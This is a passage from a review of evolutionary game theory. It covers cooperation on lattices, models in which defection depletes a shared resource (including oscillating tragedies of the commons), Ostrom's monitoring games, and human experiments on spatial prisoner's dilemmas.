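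Neither work shows that the jump occurs on a lattice. Villegas and Meloni's lattice simulations of three-player games covered only payoffs at which cooperation dies out continuously. They note that the position of a first-order transition in two dimensions would depend on the payoffs at which the border between the phases stops moving, which may differ from the well-mixed threshold.

### Individuals that move and remember

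In most lattice models, a player's payoff comes only from its current neighbours. Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013), in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*, objected that a bacterium gathers fitness through many interactions over its whole life before it reproduces. Their example is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some strains release molecules that bind scarce iron, which every nearby cell can then use.

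In their model, individuals play the donation game with b = 1 against random neighbours, and an individual's fitness is 1 plus its average payoff so far. A neighbour of the other type replaces an individual at a rate proportional to the neighbour's fitness. Individuals also swap places with neighbours at a rate of M per lifetime.

Every simulation ended with only one type left. Cooperators took over when both the cost and the mobility were low enough, and free riders did otherwise. Without movement, the critical cost was 0.347 on a line and 0.163 on the square lattice. The second value corresponds to T = 1.19 and S = −0.19, so cooperators can fill the lattice in a prisoner's dilemma, which does not happen there under ordinary noisy imitation.

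Cooperators on a line always died out when Gelimson and colleagues let only the latest game count. A cooperator and a free rider at the border both have one neighbour of each type, so the free rider earns more from current games. Memory can offset this advantage, because a cooperator that has lived deep inside its cluster arrives at the border with a high average payoff from earlier games. On the square lattice, cooperators could survive without memory, because a cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours.

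Movement mixes defectors into the clusters of cooperators, and very fast movement makes the population well mixed. At mobility M = 0.5, the thresholds hardly change. The critical cost is 0.161 on the square lattice and 0.362 on the line, where it is slightly higher than without movement. The thresholds fall steeply at higher mobility. Gelimson and colleagues conclude that the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice can explain cooperation among microbes only if a cell takes about as long to reach a neighbouring cell as to reproduce, which they think is rare in nature.

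Measurements by Gelimson and colleagues suggest that the flip from all cooperators to all free riders is not a first-order transition, although it looks like one. They recorded how large the clusters of the losing type became and how long they lasted. Both should stay limited near a first-order transition, but both grew as power laws as the cost approached its critical value. On the square lattice, the exponents were about 0.74 for size and 1.25 for lifetime, close to the directed percolation values of 0.734 and 1.295. On the line, they matched the voter model, in which the final share jumps but clusters still grow without limit at the threshold, so no metastable phase exists.

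Directed percolation normally has a coexistence phase on one side of the threshold, but Gelimson and colleagues saw none on the square lattice. They infer that directed percolation doesn't require one. The phase may instead exist in a range of costs too narrow to detect on their lattices, which had at most 300 × 300 sites. The range is also narrow for ordinary imitators at high noise.

### Stakes that grow with wealth

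In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (March 2026), Lee, Jeong and Lee used the donation game with b = 1 and multiplied its payoffs by a small constant ε times the wealth of the poorer player. Each player starts with a wealth of 1 and adds each round's payoffs to it. When a player revises her strategy, she copies one of her neighbours and is more likely to choose one with a higher payoff. Thomas Chadefaux and Dirk Helbing had studied a version without noise in 2010.

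Without the wealth factor, cooperators on a line win if the cost c is below 1/2. With it, at ε = 0.01 and moderate noise, they win up to about c = 0.695, which corresponds to T = 3.28 and S = −2.28. Below that threshold, cooperators lose ground at first but eventually fill the population.

The reason is a feedback between the speed of the border and the difference in wealth across it. Two cooperators who play each other grow richer every round, while two defectors stay at 1. As defectors advance along the line, the players they convert stop growing, those first converted being the poorest. If the border retreats at v sites per step, the wealth of each player exceeds that of the next by the factor

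$$r=[1+8\varepsilon(1-c)]^{1/v}.$$

A slower retreat makes this wealth gradient steeper. This raises the stakes of games among the cooperators behind the border relative to games across it, which slows the retreat further. If r exceeds 1/(2(1 − c)), the cooperators begin to advance.

For c above 0.695, the two effects can balance, and the border retreats steadily until everyone defects. At c = 0.695, the stable balance merges with an unstable one and both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). Solving the equations at that point gives r of about 1.28 and a retreat of one site every ten steps. For c slightly below 0.695, no steady retreat is possible. The border stalls, wealth accumulates behind it, r rises to about 1.64, and the cooperators reverse their retreat and take over the line.

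The discontinuity Lee and colleagues derived is the jump in r from 1.28 to 1.64. The final share of cooperators also switches between 0 and 1, but it does that at c = 1/2 in the ordinary game, without the wealth factor. The two games differ in the border's speed, which passes smoothly through zero in the ordinary game but drops to zero from a finite value when wealth is included. Simulations of 4,000 players, with 100 runs at each setting, agreed closely with the calculated gradient and threshold. The unstable balance above the threshold also suggests that a large enough head start in wealth could save the cooperators at costs where equal starting wealth leads everyone to defect, as expected if two outcomes compete.

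More noise helps cooperation on a line, because a border that wanders back and forth stays longer at each site and gives the gradient time to build. A small population may lose its last cooperators before the gradient builds, so the critical cost rises with the number of players.

On the square lattice, Lee and colleagues only ran simulations, mainly with 64 × 64 players. Cooperators again recovered after an early decline, even at c = 0.45. Without the wealth factor, the critical cost is 1/4 in the limit of high noise. But noise can also break a region of cooperators into small pieces that die out before they grow rich, so cooperation does best at an intermediate noise level. Nobody has derived the jump in two dimensions, where a border can bend and break, or tested for it by finite-size scaling.

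## Models in which defection uses up a shared resource

In the lattice games described so far, payoffs stay fixed however long defection lasts. A model of depletion, as on Hardin's pasture, must include the amount of the resource left as well as the share of cooperators. Players' choices change the amount left, which in turn changes their payoffs.

### A game that moves with the resource

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, proposed the version on which much later work builds. The resource n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete), and every payoff slides in a straight line between two values. For example, R(n) = (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁, where the subscript 0 marks the payoff at depletion and 1 the payoff with the resource intact. The share of cooperators ρ and the resource then follow

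$$\varepsilon\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\rho(1-\rho)\,[U_C(\rho,n)-U_D(\rho,n)],\qquad \frac{dn}{dt}=n(1-n)\,[\theta\rho-(1-\rho)].$$

The first equation is the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, with U_C and U_D as average payoffs per game. When ε is small, players change their behaviour much faster than the resource changes. In the second equation, defectors degrade the resource at rate 1 and cooperators restore it at rate θ, so the resource can hold steady between its two extremes only when ρ = 1/(1 + θ), whatever the payoffs. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1, and also prevents a resource at exactly zero from recovering.

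With the resource intact, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome then depends on which game the players face at depletion.

| Game at depletion | Further condition | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | All defect, resource gone |
| Stag hunt | none | All defect, resource gone |
| Hawk-dove | m < 1/(1 + θ) | A share m still cooperates, resource gone |
| Hawk-dove | m > 1/(1 + θ) | Resource settles at an intermediate level |
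| Harmony | (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀) > (P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) | Resource settles at an intermediate level |
| Harmony | (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀) < (P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) | Growing oscillations |

Here m is the stable share of cooperators in the hawk-dove game at depletion, (S₀ − P₀)/(S₀ − P₀ + T₀ − R₀).

In the stag hunt row, the commons collapses even though cooperators can persist in a stag hunt. If everyone cooperates on a depleted pasture, the resource recovers, but its recovery turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Defectors then take over and use up the resource, and too few cooperators remain to restore it again. In a well-mixed population, the commons therefore survives only if S₀ > P₀, meaning that a lone cooperator among defectors gets a higher payoff than the defectors do when the resource is depleted.

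A commons can also collapse with most people cooperating. Weitz and colleagues simulate θ = 0.2 with these payoffs:

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Replete | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The depleted game is hawk-dove with m = 3/4, so 75 per cent of players still cooperate when the resource is depleted. Cooperators restore the resource at only a fifth of the rate at which defectors degrade it, so 83 per cent of the population must cooperate to hold it steady. At 75 per cent, the bracket in the second equation is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = −0.1, and the resource falls to zero.

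Oddly for a tragedy, everyone in the collapsed state earns 4.75 per game, more than the 3 that full cooperators earn with the resource intact. This is easy to fix because the dynamics in a well-mixed population depend only on payoff differences. Subtracting 4.5 from R₀ and T₀ and 3.5 from S₀ and P₀ leaves the dynamics unchanged and cuts income at depletion to 0.5.

In this model, the shared resource survives only when S₀ is above 6. The transition from collapse to survival is continuous. As S₀ rises past 6, the level at which the resource settles increases gradually from zero, reaching about 8 per cent of its maximum at S₀ = 7 and about 21 per cent at S₀ = 9.

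### Why some commons oscillate

The two harmony rows are easier to understand on the T–S plane, where the game played at each resource level n is a point. This point moves from the harmony region at n = 0 to the prisoner's dilemma region at n = 1, and the condition in the table determines which region it crosses in between.

Weitz and colleagues give an example of each kind. In the first, as the resource goes from depleted to replete, R rises from 3.5 to 4, T from 2 to 4.5 and P from 0.75 to 1.25, while S stays at 1. Cooperating is the better reply to a defector only below n = 1/2, but it is the better reply to a cooperator up to n = 3/4. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, where either strategy can persist once it is common. Cooperators therefore stay common as the resource recovers past 1/2, and defectors stay common as it falls back below 3/4. The population shows hysteresis,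 and changes in the resource drive it around the loop.

In the second example the payoffs change in the opposite order. T overtakes R at n = 1/3 and P overtakes S only at n = 0.49, so the game passes through hawk-dove, where a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable. With θ = 2, the system spirals in to a state with one third cooperators and the resource at about 40 per cent.

If the path runs exactly through the corner T = 1, S = 0, the population follows a closed orbit whose size depends on where it started. This happens when depletion swaps the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, so that 3, 0, 5, 1 becomes 5, 1, 3, 0.

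Weitz and colleagues call the growing oscillations an "oscillating tragedy of the commons". They proved that the swings approach the extremes of the diagram, with the population spending longer and longer near each of four states: cooperators with a full resource, defectors with a full resource, defectors with an empty one, and cooperators with an empty one. In each cycle, the losing strategy becomes rarer than before by the time conditions favour it, so it takes longer to recover and the resource changes more in the meantime. The speed ε doesn't affect whether this happens. As payoffs cross the boundary, the long-run size of the swings jumps from zero to the full range, so this boundary is abrupt, unlike the hawk-dove boundary.

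A finite population cannot follow such a cycle for long. In a population of 10,000 players, a cooperator share of one in a million means that no cooperators are left, and if players only imitate one another, cooperation cannot return.

The outcome also depends on the learning rule. *The madness of people* (2023) replaces imitation with the logit rule in a range of payoffs where imitators always end with universal defection and no resource. As players become more responsive to payoffs, the outcome changes from collapse to a lasting resource, then to cycles, then back to collapse. For some settings, collapse and a cycle are both stable, and the starting state determines which one occurs. The collapse at low responsiveness is less surprising, because players who choose nearly at random split evenly between the two strategies, and cooperation by half the population can't sustain the resource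 if θ is below 1.

### Putting players and resource on a lattice

Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, built an individual-based version of the model. A random player meets an opponent and reproduces at a rate equal to her payoff, and her offspring replaces a third individual. With 10,000 well-mixed players, this reproduces all the outcomes in the table, except that the oscillating populations eventually reach an absorbing state. If the offspring instead replaces the opponent, as in many spatial models, a meeting between two cooperators or two defectors changes nothing, so R and P drop out of the dynamics and the simulations no longer match the equations.

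In the lattice model, each player on a 100 × 100 grid interacts with and can replace only its four nearest neighbours. Each site has its own resource, which its occupant restores or degrades and which can spread to neighbouring sites. Lin and Weitz compared no spreading, moderate spreading and instant mixing over the whole lattice. They fixed the replete payoffs at 3, 0, 5, 1 and θ at 2, and varied the depleted game over 1,681 combinations of S₀ − P₀ and R₀ − T₀, each from −2 to 2, with 20 runs per combination. They counted a run as a collapse if the resource averaged below 1 per cent over the last fifth of the run, and as an oscillating tragedy if the resource's swings covered more than 98 per cent of its range.

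Compared with a well-mixed population, the lattice shrank the region of collapse where the depleted game is a stag hunt (R₀ > T₀ and S₀ < P₀, the stag hunt row of the table) and enlarged it where the depleted game is hawk-dove. In the stag hunt case, a well-mixed commons always collapses, but some lattice runs kept their resource. Lin and Weitz looked more closely at payoffs with R₀ − T₀ > θ(P₀ − S₀), where both outcomes occurred. In this range, cooperators can retake a depleted patch with a smaller local share than they need to hold the resource steady.

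What the survivors looked like depended on how fast the resource spread:

- Without spreading, cooperators moved outward in a circular wave, leaving patches of restored resource behind them for defectors to invade.
- With moderate spreading, small groups of cooperators wandered about and divided, each with a trail of resource and defectors in pursuit.
- With instant mixing, one large cluster swelled and shrank with growing swings until the cooperators died out.

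Oscillating tragedies of the commons lasted only when mixing was instant. Distant patches that share one resource rise and fall together. If the patches have separate resources, they can be at different stages, and cooperators from a recovering patch can reach one that has collapsed.

It is not known whether the boundary of collapse is abrupt on this lattice. The maps show what fraction of 20 runs survived, for one lattice size and one starting state, and a mixed result could come from a first-order transition or from chance extinctions in a small population. The choice of payoffs is a bigger worry. For the patterns just described, Lin and Weitz set R₀ = 2.5, S₀ = 5.5, T₀ = 1 and P₀ = 6, so two defectors on ruined land get 6 each, twice what two cooperators get on intact land. On a lattice, unlike in a well-mixed population, the levels of the payoffs matter as well as their differences, because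 a cooperator at the edge of a cluster mostly meets other cooperators and spreads at a rate that depends on R₀ itself. The boundaries could be elsewhere if payoffs fell as the resource ran down.

### Local resources and myopic players

Chen, Guan and Wu (*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, 2025) instead used myopic players on a 400 × 400 lattice. Each player draws half of her usable resource from her own site and an eighth from each neighbouring site. Her choice then raises or lowers the resource on the same five sites in the same proportions, and the parameter μ sets the size of the change at each decision. The resource doesn't spread by itself.

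The payoffs are R = 5, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 2 when the resource is depleted, and R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 2 when it is full. A player with g cooperating neighbours and usable resource n earns g/4 − 2n more per game by cooperating than by defecting, so apart from rare errors she cooperates when n is below g/8.

On the earlier phase diagram, with payoffs on the usual scale, this game moves from T = 2/3, S = 0 at depletion to T = 4/3, S = −2/3 at full resource. It crosses the first-order line S = T − 1 at n = 1/4, where the noise is about 0.013, far below the critical value of about 0.19 in the same units. If the resource were equal everywhere, cooperation would be the favoured phase below n = 1/4 and defection above it. Each phase moves the resource towards the range where the other is favoured. A uniform population overshoots n = 1/4 in both directions, cooperating until n is near 1/2 and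 defecting until n is near 0, so it keeps oscillating.

Chen, Guan and Wu found such oscillations when the resource changed slowly. At θ = 1.5 and μ = 0.007, the lattice went from scarce resource and few cooperators, through recovery, to plentiful resource and few cooperators in 54 steps. Faster resource change stopped the oscillations. At θ = 2, the population oscillated with μ = 0.005 but settled with μ = 0.016, after spiral waves had broken up into moving clusters. The critical μ is highest at θ = 1 and lower on either side. Equations for a well-mixed version gave the same kind of transition at larger μ, so the clusters make the steady state easier to reach.

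Only the average over the lattice is steady. Clusters of cooperators keep moving towards poor sites and restoring them, while clusters of defectors keep moving towards rich sites and depleting them. Each site therefore still goes through repeated depletion and recovery, out of step with distant sites. In the simulations, the average share of cooperators is 1/(1 + θ), as the resource balance requires.

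Near the critical μ, some runs settled while others with identical settings were still oscillating after a long time. Either two competing states or one very slow transition could produce this behavior. Sweeping μ up and down on lattices of several sizes could distinguish between them.

Chen, Guan and Wu report no region of lasting collapse, and their payoffs largely explain why. At depletion S and P are both 2, so a player with no resource and four defecting neighbours earns the same from either strategy and cooperates half the time. The equality of S and P also kept cooperators alive on the border S = 0 of the ordinary game. If S₀ were 1.5 instead of 2, the player would cooperate about once in 10²² decisions, and a depleted lattice full of defectors would stay that way. The resource also grows in fixed steps, so it can recover from zero, whereas in the model of Weitz and colleagues it can't.

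### Harvesters who move to better ground

*Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion* (Yao and Cooney, 2025) models harvesters who can leave poor sites by moving along a continuous line. Low-effort harvesters correspond to cooperators and high-effort harvesters to defectors. Both kinds reproduce according to their payoffs, die faster where it is crowded, move at random and drift towards places with more resource. The resource also spreads, and its level at each place moves towards the local share of low-effort harvesters.

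This last rule comes from Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, who built their framework with cases such as fisheries in mind. In a fishery, the reward for intensive fishing depends on the stock, and the stock depends on how many boats fish intensively. Yao and Cooney assume that even a population of high-effort harvesters takes less than the resource can bear, so n = 0 stands for the poorest state that harvesting can produce, not total collapse. The model can show whether movement leaves the commons richer or poorer.

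In Yao and Cooney's main example, the population without movement settles with half the harvesters making low effort and a resource level of 0.5. They then varied how strongly low-effort harvesters move toward better places, keeping this sensitivity at 0.02 for the others. When the sensitivity of low-effort harvesters is below 0.0646, an even spread of harvesters and resource is stable. Above that threshold, both form clumps, because low-effort harvesters gather in good places and improve them further, leaving the poor places to those who degrade them. Just above the threshold, the best places have more resource and give higher payoffs than they would under the even spread. But the average resource and payoff both fall as the sensitivity rises, and at a sensitivity of 0.1 the resource is below 0.5 even in the best places.

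The onset looks continuous, because payoffs at the peaks rise steeply just above the threshold but apparently don't jump. At high sensitivity, the pattern takes a long time to settle. In one run, about nine clumps formed early and merged until six were left, and more may still merge. Although each low-effort harvester who moves does what is sensible locally, these moves leave the commons as a whole worse off.

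### A lattice without full defection

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, reported that a square lattice removes the all-defector state. They attribute this to clusters of cooperators, but for the prisoner's dilemma the result follows almost entirely from how they set up the payoffs.

Their environment has no memory. Its quality equals the current share of cooperators, so n = ρ at every moment. And as the environment degrades, the payoffs reverse completely: cooperators receive what defectors would have received, and the other way round. In a well-mixed population this gives

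$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\rho(1-\rho)(2\rho-1)\,[(1-\rho)(S-P)+\rho(R-T)].$$

The square bracket is the ordinary payoff difference between cooperating and defecting, which is negative throughout the prisoner's dilemma. The new factor 2ρ − 1 is also negative when fewer than half the players cooperate, so the two minus signs cancel and cooperators increase. The population settles at exactly half cooperators for every prisoner's dilemma, however large the temptation, so all-defect is unstable even without a lattice.

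The simulations used a 100 × 100 lattice of players who imitated their neighbours with some noise, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. When nearly everyone defects, the payoffs are reversed, so a lone cooperator gets P = 2 from each of her four neighbours, 8 in all. Each neighbour gets R = 3 from her and S = 1 from each of three defectors, 6 in all. The neighbours therefore copy her, and cooperation spreads from a single player without a protective cluster. In the end about 35 per cent of players cooperated, compared with 50 per cent in a well-mixed population, so the lattice lowered cooperation in the dilemma.

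Spatial structure may matter more in their other case, where P = 0 and T is above 3. The game is a snowdrift game when the environment is intact, and reversal turns it into a stag hunt at full degradation. All-defect is then stable in a well-mixed population, and a lone cooperator earns nothing. But a cooperator on the flat side of a block gets 3T from her fellow cooperators, which is more than 9, while the defector facing her gets 6. Clusters can therefore rescue cooperation here, much as they did for Lin and Weitz, and Chen, Zhang and Li found about 18 per cent cooperators on the lattice.

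Even so, the all-defector state remains absorbing for imitators on any lattice, and the only question is how often a population falls into it. At T = 3.5, runs that started with more than about 15 per cent cooperators settled near 20 per cent, and those that started with fewer averaged about 4 per cent. Each curve is an average over 20 runs, so the 4 per cent could be a second, low-cooperation state, as Chen, Zhang and Li interpret it, or it could come from 4 runs at 20 per cent and 16 in which cooperators died out. Data from the individual runs could show which explanation is right.

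Complete reversal of the payoffs is a strong assumption about any real commons, because it implies that two players who cooperate in a ruined environment get T each, more than the R they would get in a healthy one. The model also leaves out the resource's memory, so the resource recovers as soon as its users show restraint, which is hardly how a depleted field behaves. With the same reversed payoffs but a resource that takes time to change, Weitz and colleagues got endless cycles instead of a steady state at one half.

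### When all-defect can stand for a depleted commons

The all-defector phase reasonably represents a depleted commons if restraint never becomes the better choice as the resource runs down. If the game remains a prisoner's dilemma at every resource level n, the resource doesn't affect which strategy wins in a well-mixed population, and depletion follows from universal defection. This might describe a fishery where scarcity drives up the price of the last fish. The comparison is less certain on a lattice, because a changing resource also moves the game within the prisoner's dilemma region, and imitators can sustain some cooperation near that region's corner.

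If scarcity gives restraint the higher payoff, the fixed-payoff diagram can mislead in two ways. A point deep in its all-defector phase may describe the commons only while the resource is abundant, and the resource may later recover from depletion, settle at an intermediate level or oscillate. A commons can also be exhausted while 75 per cent of its users cooperate, which a diagram showing only strategies would miss.

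Depletion in practice is also a matter of degree. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) reviews the standard economic model of an open fishery, in which boats keep joining until the catch only just covers the cost of fishing. At that point the fishery earns its users no profit, but some fish remain, and more remain when they cost more to catch. This outcome is closer to a mixed phase with low payoffs than to an all-defect phase, unless fishing costs almost nothing or fish prices are very high.

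### Ostrom's objection

Scholars had used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that a commons needs either private owners or a strong state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Li and colleagues recount that her field evidence contradicted the scholars' argument, because many communities had long governed their commons themselves. She identified eight features that robust arrangements share, including clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

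On this view, the users of a commons are often not in a prisoner's dilemma, because their own rules have changed the payoffs. Suppose that a defector pays a fine F with probability d. Defecting against a cooperator then yields T − dF on average, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once

$$dF > T-R .$$

In the standard dilemma with T = 2 and R = 1, a fine of 2 is enough to deter defection against a cooperator if the community catches more than half of all offenders, and a fine of 10 is enough if it catches more than a tenth. Frequent monitoring can thus replace harsh punishment. Li and colleagues write that cooperation becomes dominant when dF > T − R, but cooperating must also be the better choice against a defector, which requires dF > P − S if the fine applies there too. If only the first condition holds, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on the starting state.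 Repetition changes the game in a similar way. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is better whenever players value the next round at more than (T − R)/(T − P) of the present one, or one half in this example.

This leaves open who does the monitoring, which takes effort. Franz Weissing and Ostrom addressed this with a game about an irrigation canal. The farmer whose turn it is can take more water than her share, and the farmer waiting for his turn can watch her or not. She gains by stealing if he doesn't watch, and he gains by watching if she steals. But if he watches, she does better to be honest, and then his watching is wasted effort. So generally no pair of fixed choices is stable, and both farmers randomize between their two options.

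Let B be the gain from stealing, F the fine, C the cost of watching, W the watcher's reward for catching a thief and d the chance that watching succeeds. In the simplest version, where a thief who is caught keeps the water but pays the fine, each farmer is indifferent when

$$\text{rate of watching}=\frac{B}{dF},\qquad \text{rate of stealing}=\frac{C}{dW}.$$

Doubling the fine halves the amount of watching but does not change the amount of theft. The community can reduce theft only by making watching easier, more effective or better rewarded.

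This game isn't on the T–S plane. The two players have different roles, and neither has a choice that is best whatever the other does. Like matching pennies, the game also has no potential, because the switching players' gains around the loop of four switches, from honest and unwatched through theft and watching and back, total d(F + W) instead of zero. The exact results for myopic players therefore don't apply, and a canal lined with such farmers would need its own phase diagram.

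## Experiments with people on lattices

Each phase diagram depends on an assumption about how players revise their strategies, so experiments can help show which diagrams apply to people. Several groups have run experiments in which volunteers at computers play for real money, each linked to a few anonymous others as if they were neighbours on a lattice.

### Fixed neighbours and shuffled neighbours

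In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues placed 400 biology students on 4 × 4 lattices, in 25 groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, a student made one choice against all four neighbours and then saw what each of them had chosen and earned. Two cooperators got 30 cents each and two defectors got 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. On the usual scale this is T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a donation game in which the benefit is three times the cost. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same. In the other 10, a computer gave everybody a new random position before every round.

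Cooperation started at about 70 per cent both in groups with fixed neighbours and in groups whose players were shuffled between rounds, and it declined together in the two. No difference between them was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although people with fixed neighbours should cooperate more if clusters protect cooperators. By Traulsen and colleagues' counts, only 27 per cent of choices in the first 24 rounds of the fixed groups were cooperative. However, the lattice was very small, and even after shuffling, a player had a 4 in 15 chance of meeting any given member of her group in the next round.

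Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used a larger lattice and stayed as close as they could to Nowak and May's simulations. They had 169 students in Madrid play on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The payoffs were 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so T = 1.43 and S = 0. The same people played three parts in a row:

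| Part | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 47 | Started above 50 per cent, levelled off after about 25 rounds |
| Shuffled every round | 60 | About 20 per cent throughout |
| Fixed neighbours, new positions | 58 | Started at 32 per cent, soon fell to about the same level |

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which used the same payoffs with 1,229 school students in Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation followed almost the same path in both, although simulations had suggested that uneven networks are especially good for cooperation. It dropped quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly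 to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds. In a further 59 rounds with shuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

Players in both Spanish experiments had played with fixed neighbours before the shuffled rounds, so experience may partly explain why cooperation started low in those rounds. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups for the two conditions, and cooperation started equally high in both.

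### Comparison with the diagrams

None of the three standard update rules fits these results. If players always copy the best-paid of eight neighbours, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators grows in all directions at T = 1.43, so cooperation should dominate. When Grujić and colleagues simulated this rule on a 13 × 13 lattice, they got either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, depending on the starting arrangement, but never a level similar to that in their experiment. Under noisy imitation on the square lattice, cooperators die out when the temptation is only slightly above 1, so the school students should all have ended up defecting.

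The myopic rule seems to do better, though its agreement with the Aragón result is probably a coincidence. On the border S = 0, about 23 per cent of myopic players on the square lattice keep cooperating even at very high temptation, not far from the 30 per cent in Aragón. Amaral, Perc and colleagues (2017), in *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration*, also found a minimum level of cooperation in simulations of this rule, and they argue that human play can have more in common with such innovative rules than with imitation. But a myopic player on this border cooperates half the time if none of her neighbours do, and less often as more of them cooperate, whereas people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours did. The myopic rule also fails at the German students' payoffs, where it predicts about 3 cooperators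 in 10,000 at K = 0.25.

### What the players were doing

In the first rounds of the German experiment, 62 per cent of choices were consistent with copying the best-paid neighbour. A player choosing at random between two options would also match this rule half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues doubled the 38 per cent of mismatches to estimate that about three quarters of early choices were random. The mismatches fell by about 4 per cent per round, which leaves roughly 30 per cent random choices by the end. Simulations with this mixture of copying and random choice reproduced the decline in cooperation and showed almost no difference between fixed and shuffled neighbours.

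People also often switched strategy when none of their neighbours was using the other one. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although the second figure comes from only 45 cases. This behaviour, known as exploration, makes it hard for clusters to last and means that all-defect is not an absorbing state for people.

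Payoffs did have some influence. Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with her best-paid neighbour among those using the other strategy, and fitted the noisy imitation formula to her chance of switching. With payoffs in euros, they found β = 1.20 ± 0.25, where β takes the place of 1/K. At this value, a player would switch with probability 0.77 if the neighbour had earned a euro more and 0.23 if the neighbour had earned a euro less. One unit on the usual payoff scale is 20 cents in this game, so the fit corresponds to a noise K of about 4. In simulations of noisy imitation, cooperators do best at K near 0.3, and the coexistence phase is already narrow at K = 1. The comparison is rough because the simulated players compare themselves with a random neighbour.

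In Madrid, Grujić and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of choices were consistent with copying the best-paid neighbour. To see how much of this was chance, they reassigned the players' recorded sequences of choices to random positions on the lattice a thousand times. The shuffled choices were consistent with copying about as often as the real ones. In a questionnaire, no player mentioned copying the best-paid neighbour.

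They found that a pattern they call moody conditional cooperation described the players better. A player who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again if many of her neighbours cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, she was more likely than not to cooperate again when at least three of her eight neighbours had cooperated. A player who has just defected seldom cooperates, and is slightly less likely to do so when more neighbours cooperated. In that part, 91 of the 169 players fitted this pattern, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. A simulation with these types of player reproduced the final level of cooperation and the spread of earnings.

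Some of the apparent mood could come from differences between people, since those who have just cooperated tend to be more cooperative in general. Grujić and colleagues reduced this problem by removing players who almost always cooperated or almost always defected, and the pattern remained. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both their lattice and their uneven network. Their players saw their neighbours' payoffs, but the largest payoff difference they saw did not help predict their next choice.

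This would explain why the network mattered so little. If people respond to their neighbours' actions and ignore their payoffs, the higher payoffs in a cluster of cooperators do not spread cooperation as they do among imitators. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result. It simulated the measured mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population and on very different networks. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) similarly found that the network mattered little among simulated players who always choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, and so also ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

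Researchers still disagree about imitation and about how players respond to shuffling. In Madrid, conditional cooperation reversed when the neighbours changed every round, presumably because players could no longer reward or punish the same people. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the choices of the 400 German students and found that they revised their strategies in the same way whether their neighbours stayed fixed or changed. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested imitation more directly by running 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with and without payoff information. Players who could see the payoffs imitated more successful neighbours. People therefore most likely combine reciprocity, frequent exploration and some imitation, in proportions that vary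 with the setting.

### The benefit-to-cost rule

Another possible reason why lattices did not help is that the payoffs were too harsh. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour b. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that for players with k neighbours each, selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c}>k.$$

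The rule assumes death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and one of its neighbours fills the empty site, with probability proportional to fitness. In a social version, a player forgets her strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring successful neighbours. The rule also assumes that the population is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change fitness only slightly and replacement is nearly random.

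The factor k comes from the competition between a cooperator and a defector for the same empty site. When replacement is nearly random, neighbours resemble each other because many of them descend from the same recent ancestor. In the pair approximation, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among her other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has. She gains b from this extra cooperator but loses c for each of her k neighbours, so she has the advantage if b is larger than kc.

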